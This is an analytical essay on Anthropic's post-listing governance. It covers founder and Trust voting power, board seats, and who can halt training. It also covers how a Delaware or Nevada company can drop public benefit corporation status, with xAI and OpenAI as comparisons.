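Only Class A and Class N shares carry a financial stake. Founder LLC and the Trust have separate powers, so neither can outvote the other on matters the other controls.

Inside Founder LLC, each continuing founder, including Dario Amodei, has one vote regardless of how much he or she owns. Four of the seven can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote. If the founders cannot produce a majority, their 50.1% is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favored a proposal, it would get 60% of the total. Public investors can therefore decide a matter only when no four founders agree.

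The founders keep these votes even if they sell or donate nearly all their stock. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% of it and still have a say over Class F. All seven have pledged to give away 80%. Founders who had done so would lose much less from a pause than they would today, and might be more willing to order one. They would also share less of the loss that they imposed on other stockholders. Anthropic warned investors that their interests may differ from those of the founders, Founder LLC and the Trust.

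### The fourth Trust seat

Anthropic told investors that the Trust would generally elect a majority of the board, but the Trust fully controls only three of its four seats.

According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an automated digest of a CTV News report, the Trust nominates the director for the remaining seat, but the board's nominating committee must consent to any appointment or removal. The founders will probably control that committee, according to the report. Founder LLC's votes normally decide who fills the other three seats. If the Trust's three directors and the founders' three disagree about a pause, the director in the jointly controlled seat has the deciding vote.

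Because the Trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. The exemption therefore helps the founders influence who completes the Trust-elected majority.

As of October 7, one of the Trust's four board seats was empty because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the Trust had not replaced him. The board had three directors from the Trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three elected by stockholders (Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi), so the Trust's directors lacked a majority of the votes even though the Trust had a majority of the authorized seats. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director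 and had no conflict of interest.

### Who can end the Trust now

The old 85% threshold for overriding the Trust may no longer apply after the listing. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust "with the employees." That would be a much smaller group than 85% of all stockholders, and it would exclude people who had only bought shares on Nasdaq.

The claim is plausible but unconfirmed. Anthropic says on the prospectus cover that Class E shares vote on "certain limited matters," but does not list them there. Popular AI describes these as specified protections, which would fit a right to approve changes to the Trust. Such a right would also explain why Anthropic created Class E, since employees' votes would be of little use on questions that Founder LLC can already decide alone. The Reuters report says Anthropic has planned for a time when Class T stock goes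 away, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change," but does not say what vote would eliminate the stock.

These accounts leave it unclear whether the founders and employees would have to approve a change separately or could combine their votes, and whether public investors would also have to consent. The threshold could be a bare majority or near unanimity. Until those terms are clear, nobody can say exactly how secure the Trust is, and it would be a mistake to quote 85% as the current figure.

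If the old rule survived and counted votes as a general stockholder vote does, Founder LLC would start with 50.1%. It would need another 34.9%, or about 70% of the Class A votes, and the founders' own Class A shares would count toward that. The rule once required agreement among almost all the owners, but the founders would now be able to veto a proposal alone and pass one with the support of most investors.

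Delaware's default rules limit how an override could work. Under section 242 of the state's corporation law, the board must propose a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it. An amendment that harms the special rights of one class of stock also needs that class's approval in a separate vote. The trustees hold the only Class T share, so they could veto an ordinary amendment that took away its power to elect directors, however the founders and employees voted.

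An override would therefore have to use a mechanism already in the charter or the trust agreement. For instance, the trust agreement might require the trustees to give up their share after a certain vote, which would make a charter amendment unnecessary. If Anthropic added a new override to the charter for the listing, the trustees probably had to approve it, because it would have weakened their stock.

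A merger might get around the trustees' veto, because Delaware's default rules do not always give a class of stock a separate vote on a merger that eliminates it. But the board has to approve a merger first, so the founders would need the vote of at least one director besides their own three, or a tie that the chief executive could break.

Losing the Trust would not by itself end the balancing duty. According to Reuters, if someone not bound by the mission acquired the Class T stock, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. They could still lawfully choose a pause, though they would owe their seats to someone who might not want one. Ending the company's PBC status would require a different vote.

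### When the founders' share lapses

The founders' control can end only if fewer than three of the seven remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days. That starts a 450-day transition, so the process takes about a year and a half from the day the fifth founder leaves. The company then redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

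Public investors would then gain real influence over the directors whom the Trust does not choose. But the board would divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hedge fund that wanted to end a pause could not replace all of those directors at one annual meeting. The Trust's share does not expire, so its position would be stronger than before. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point on.

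If an override depends on Class F and Class E votes, it would have to end or pass to someone else when those shares cease to exist. Giving it to the Class A holders would greatly increase investors' power over the Trust. Letting it end would leave no stockholder able to remove the trustees, who choose their own successors, which is what Fried and Reiter dislike about OpenAI.

### The Trust's directors halt training

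Suppose all seven seats are full. The three directors whom the Trust controls and the director in the jointly controlled seat vote to halt training for six months. The Amodeis and the third stockholder-elected director vote against it. The halt takes effect even though the chief executive opposes it.

Founder LLC's 50.1% would do little to help the founders restart the run. They cannot use it to remove the Class T directors, and they already decide who holds the other three seats. They could pass a stockholder resolution in favor of restarting, but the board could ignore it. The nominating committee also could not dismiss the director who cast the deciding vote by itself. A removal requires the committee's consent, but presumably it would also need the Trust's support.

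If thezvi is right about the override, four founders could still try to use it by directing the Class F vote and asking employees for their Class E votes. The employees might refuse. According to thezvi, Class E votes depend almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity, so those who pledged the most would have the most votes. They may care more about safety than colleagues who hope to get rich do. But a lower share price would leave less money for the charities they support, and some of them might think Anthropic does more good by staying ahead of its rivals.

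The length of the halt would matter too. A listed company generally needs weeks to organize a contested stockholder vote, although a vote of founders and employees alone might be quicker. A three-week halt to repair security controls could end before a vote was complete, while a six-month halt would leave plenty of time for one.

The founders' strongest leverage might be their importance to the company. They run it, and many researchers would probably follow them if they left. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that a crisis like OpenAI's could happen there. Israel's claim that it could not is hard to defend once the Trust's directors can form a majority. If those directors fired a chief executive who resisted a halt, they could face a staff revolt like the one that brought Altman back. A prudent board would try to persuade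 at least some of the founders before voting.

### The founders want a halt

The disagreement could also run the other way. Dario Amodei might stop a training run because he thinks the model is dangerous, and the board might meet two days later. If the other founder-backed directors supported him but the Trust's three directors and the one in the joint seat voted to resume, perhaps because they thought a less careful competitor would take the lead, he would have to restart the run or resign. Controlling half the general vote would not help the founders here either.

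The three directors who voted for the halt could appeal to the trustees. If the trustees agreed that the halt was necessary, they could replace one of their three directors who had opposed it with someone who supported it. That would turn a 4–3 defeat into a 4–3 victory without involving a court or the public stockholders. But if the new director had promised his vote in advance, a plaintiff could argue that he never made an informed decision.

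If the trustees sided with the majority, the founders would have to use the override or threaten to leave. Leaving would be a poor way to win control of the company's safety policy, because once fewer than three founders remained, the waiting period before their special share ends would begin, and the Trust, whose directors had just outvoted them, would gain influence.

The trustees are in a similar position if they want a pause and the founders do not. They can replace their own three directors overnight, but they need a fourth vote. If the director in the joint seat opposes the pause, the founders can use the nominating committee to keep that person on the board. The trustees would then lose 4–3 despite their right to elect a majority. Neither the founders nor the trustees can be sure of getting a pause without support from the other side or from that director.

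An empty joint seat would favor the founders. If the old rule on ties still applied after the listing, Dario Amodei would decide a 3–3 vote, provided he had no conflict of interest. He could then impose a halt the Trust's directors opposed or block one they wanted.

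## How a company can stop being a public benefit corporation

Directors may put the public ahead of stockholders only while their company is a PBC. If Anthropic or OpenAI became an ordinary corporation, its directors would lose the PBC safe harbor and would have to justify any later pause by its long-term value to stockholders. Investors might welcome the change. Shareholders generally don't prefer the PBC form, because it gives the board more power, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman said raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company," though he cited its mission as a reason not to become one.

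### The rules of 2013 and 2020

When the Delaware General Assembly created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, a company could stop being one only if two-thirds of the shares of every class approved, including classes that normally had no vote. A PBC needed the same approval to change its stated benefit or to enter a merger that would turn its shares into shares of a company without that benefit in its charter. Becoming a PBC required the approval of 90% of every class. Stockholders who had not agreed to the change could demand appraisal, in which the Court of Chancery sets the fair value of their shares and the company pays them that amount.

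The 2013 act gave appraisal, the right to make the company buy out a stockholder's shares, only to stockholders of a corporation that was not yet a PBC. A stockholder who had invested for the mission could vote against dropping it, but the act did not let her make the company buy her out. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), however, describes appraisal as available in conversions "to or from" the form.

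By 2019 the vote needed to become a PBC had fallen to two-thirds of the stock entitled to vote, as the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) shows. In 2020 the legislature repealed the special votes and the appraisal right. Becoming a PBC or ceasing to be one then required a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote, according to Greenberg Traurig's *2020 Amendments to the General Corporation Law of the State of Delaware*. JD Supra suggests that appraisal had deterred some companies from becoming PBCs, because they might have had to pay objecting stockholders in cash. The software company Veeva, listed since 2013, converted to a PBC in 2021.

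The original rule would have made Anthropic's status much harder to remove. The Trust's single share is a class of its own, so the trustees could have vetoed its removal. Even under the two-thirds rule that applied just before the 2020 amendments, Founder LLC would have needed about a third of the Class A votes as well as its own 50.1%.

### Who has to act today

The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* no longer contains a procedure for giving up public benefit status, so the general rules on charter amendments and mergers apply. To amend the charter, the board must first adopt a resolution that sets out the change and declares it advisable. Stockholders must then approve it by a majority of all the votes that could be cast, so not voting has the same effect as voting against it. The company files the amendment with Delaware's secretary of state, and it normally takes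 effect on filing.

Stockholders cannot start this process. They can usually amend the company's bylaws without the board, but the public benefit has to be in the charter, and only the board can propose a charter amendment. Stockholders could pass a resolution asking for one, but the board could ignore it. A board that wants to protect a pause can therefore refuse to propose the amendment. In refusing, the board is choosing between the stockholders' money and the public benefit, so section 365(b) should protect informed directors who have no conflict. The section should equally protect a board that proposes leaving.

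A class of stock gets a separate vote if an amendment would harm its own special rights. The Delaware Supreme Court read that rule narrowly in a 2024 case about Fox and Snap. Holders of nonvoting stock had claimed a separate vote on amendments that limited officers' liability, but the court held that the ability to sue officers was not a special right of their class. The right to have directors weigh a public benefit also does not belong to any one class, so a separate vote on losing it seems unlikely unless the charter provides for one.

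A merger also starts with the directors, because the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IX. Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* requires each company's board to adopt a resolution approving the agreement. A buyer could acquire a PBC for cash and, as its only stockholder, install a new board and delete the public benefit from its charter the same day. Even the 2013 supermajority rule did not cover such a sale, because it applied only when stockholders received shares or other equity in the merger. If Cook's view in *Drakes Landing* is right, directors who expect a buyer to delete the public benefit can refuse to sell for that reason.

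A company can also remain a public benefit corporation (PBC) but change its mission. The statute requires "one or more specific public benefits," which may be economic or technological. Willison found that Anthropic has already reworded its stated benefit once. If Anthropic adopted the purpose of spreading AI's economic benefits as widely as possible, its directors would keep the PBC safe harbor and would still have to consider the people the company affects. But a plaintiff could more easily argue that halting training worked against the charter's stated benefit.

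### How xAI left

Elon Musk's company xAI became a public benefit corporation in 2023 and dropped that status about a year later. It had incorporated in Nevada with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole," according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Nevada law required an outsider to assess xAI's compliance every year and required xAI to publish a report on its public impact.

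State records show that xAI gave up its public benefit corporation (PBC) status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites CNBC. The public learned of it more than a year later, after Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology found the filings. A Dailymotion summary of CNBC's report notes that Musk's lawyer was still describing xAI as a PBC in court filings against OpenAI in May 2025. Fortune also listed it as one that month.

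The filing with Nevada's secretary of state was a public record, but people would find it only if they searched for it. As a private company, xAI did not have to report charter amendments to investors under the federal rules for listed companies. Experts told CNBC that xAI had never published an impact report, so the lack of one did not show that its status had changed.

A private Delaware company could stop being a PBC with little public notice. A PBC must state its status on its stock certificates and in every notice of a stockholder meeting, but the PBC subchapter does not require it to tell the public when it gives up that status. The 2013 act required every PBC to include "public benefit corporation" or an abbreviation in its name, but this is now optional. Anthropic, PBC and OpenAI Group PBC both include the abbreviation, so a name change might alert outsiders.

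Because Anthropic is now listed, federal rules would require that, before stockholders voted on an amendment to end its public benefit corporation status, it send them a document explaining the proposal. If its charter lets stockholders act by written consent, Founder LLC could approve the change without a meeting, but Anthropic would still have to inform the other voting stockholders at least 20 days before the change took effect.

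### Anthropic's barriers

Under the default rules, Founder LLC's votes alone could make up the stockholder majority needed to give up public benefit status, because Delaware counts votes instead of shares when a charter gives some stock extra votes. The founders acquired this power late in preparing for the listing. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the prospectus and finds no founder share in the first. Without that share, the founders' ordinary stock would give them only about 15% of the vote, so they would need other investors' support.

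The founders also need a majority of the seven-member board. Founder LLC normally chooses three directors, so the fourth vote for an exit would have to come from the director in the jointly controlled seat or from one of the three directors whom the Trust controls. That vote would presumably be much easier to get if the founders first removed the Trust with the employees' help, as thezvi believes they can.

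The trustees would have no vote on an exit under the default rules. Class T stock has no vote on general stockholder matters, according to the prospectus cover, and leaving the form would not affect the Trust's power to elect directors. A charter may require more than the default, such as the Trust's consent or a separate employee vote. The cover mentions neither requirement for changes to the public benefit, although the "certain limited matters" on which Class E shares vote could include such changes. The charter that loops reviewed before the listing protected the Class T stock with extra consents. Unless the current charter protects the public benefit similarly, four founders and four directors, with the Amodeis counting toward both groups, could end Anthropic's status as a PBC.

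According to the prospectus, as quoted in a Reuters report carried by KSL, the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose" would still bind directors if the Class T stock passed to an outsider. This is because the charter and section 365 apply no matter who elects the directors, so the new holder could not lawfully order them to ignore the public.

But the assurance does not appear to make those provisions permanent. If a new holder wanted faster releases and also got the fourth board seat, it could elect directors willing to propose deleting them. Founder LLC could then refuse to approve the amendment. Once the founders' share had lapsed, the decision would normally belong to the Class A stockholders, who would have money to gain if the company no longer had to balance their financial interests against its public benefit and the interests of other people it affects.

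### OpenAI's barriers

The OpenAI Foundation can stop OpenAI from giving up its PBC status by replacing the PBC's directors before they propose the change, or by withholding the written approval needed to amend article III of the charter. Section 362 requires a PBC to identify its public benefit in its statement of purpose. OpenAI's mission-only rule is in article III and depends on that purpose, so the company could hardly give up PBC status without amending the article.

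However, the foundation could not end the company's PBC status on its own. If votes follow shares, its 26% and Microsoft's 27% in October 2025 would together have made a bare majority. The foundation also could not end that status by merging with the company, because section 363 bars nonprofit corporations without stock from merging with a PBC.

California must receive 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change in the mission. OpenAI might try to avoid that step by dropping the PBC form, leaving its promise to humanity in the charter, and claiming that the mission was unchanged. Either attorney general would have a good argument that the same words no longer had the same effect, because directors of an ordinary corporation must pursue value for stockholders. The mission-only rule is already difficult to reconcile with the PBC statute, and it would be even harder to reconcile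 with that duty.

The notice does not give California a veto. It gives the state three weeks to investigate and, if necessary, go to court.

### Suits over an earlier pause

Suppose a PBC's board halts training in January and admits that stockholders will lose money. Investors object, the board gives in, and the company becomes an ordinary corporation in April. A stockholder then sues over the January decision, arguing that the directors should have put stockholders first.

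The suit should fail. Courts generally judge directors by the duties they had when they acted, and in January the law required these directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests. The stockholder could argue that section 365(b) protects only "a director of a public benefit corporation," which the defendants no longer are. But under that reading, directors could be held liable for following a mandatory rule, and stockholders could create liability for old decisions by amending the charter. No court appears to have ruled on the question, but a judge would very probably apply the PBC safe harbor to the January decision.

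Exculpation has clearer protection because the 2020 act limits a company's power to remove an exculpation clause in a way that affects directors' earlier conduct, according to CSC's *Delaware Legislation Effective July 16 2020*. If the company deleted the clause in April, the directors could normally still rely on it for what they did in January. Section 145 similarly limits a company's power to withdraw, after the events in question, a promise in its charter or bylaws to pay directors' legal costs.

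If training is still on hold in April, the directors face a new decision under different rules. In the earlier example, releasing a model would leave stockholders $7 billion better off and do $50 billion of harm to other people. In January, the board could lawfully hold the model back because of that harm. After the exit, the directors would normally have to release it, unless they honestly believed that lawsuits, fines and lost customers would cost the company more than it would profit. They could not safely leave the old decision in place, because deliberately continuing a halt is also a decision. A careful board would meet before the amendment took effect, ask whether the company's own interests still justified the pause, and record the answer.

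A merger would also change who could sue over the January decision. Stockholders who give up their shares in a merger generally lose the right to bring a derivative suit, and the claim passes to the buyer with the company. A buyer who thought the pause had wasted money could have the company sue its former directors. The directors would have the same defenses, but they would no longer control the company's records or its legal budget. Directors who approve a sale therefore commonly ask the buyer to keep insurance for their past decisions in place for six years.
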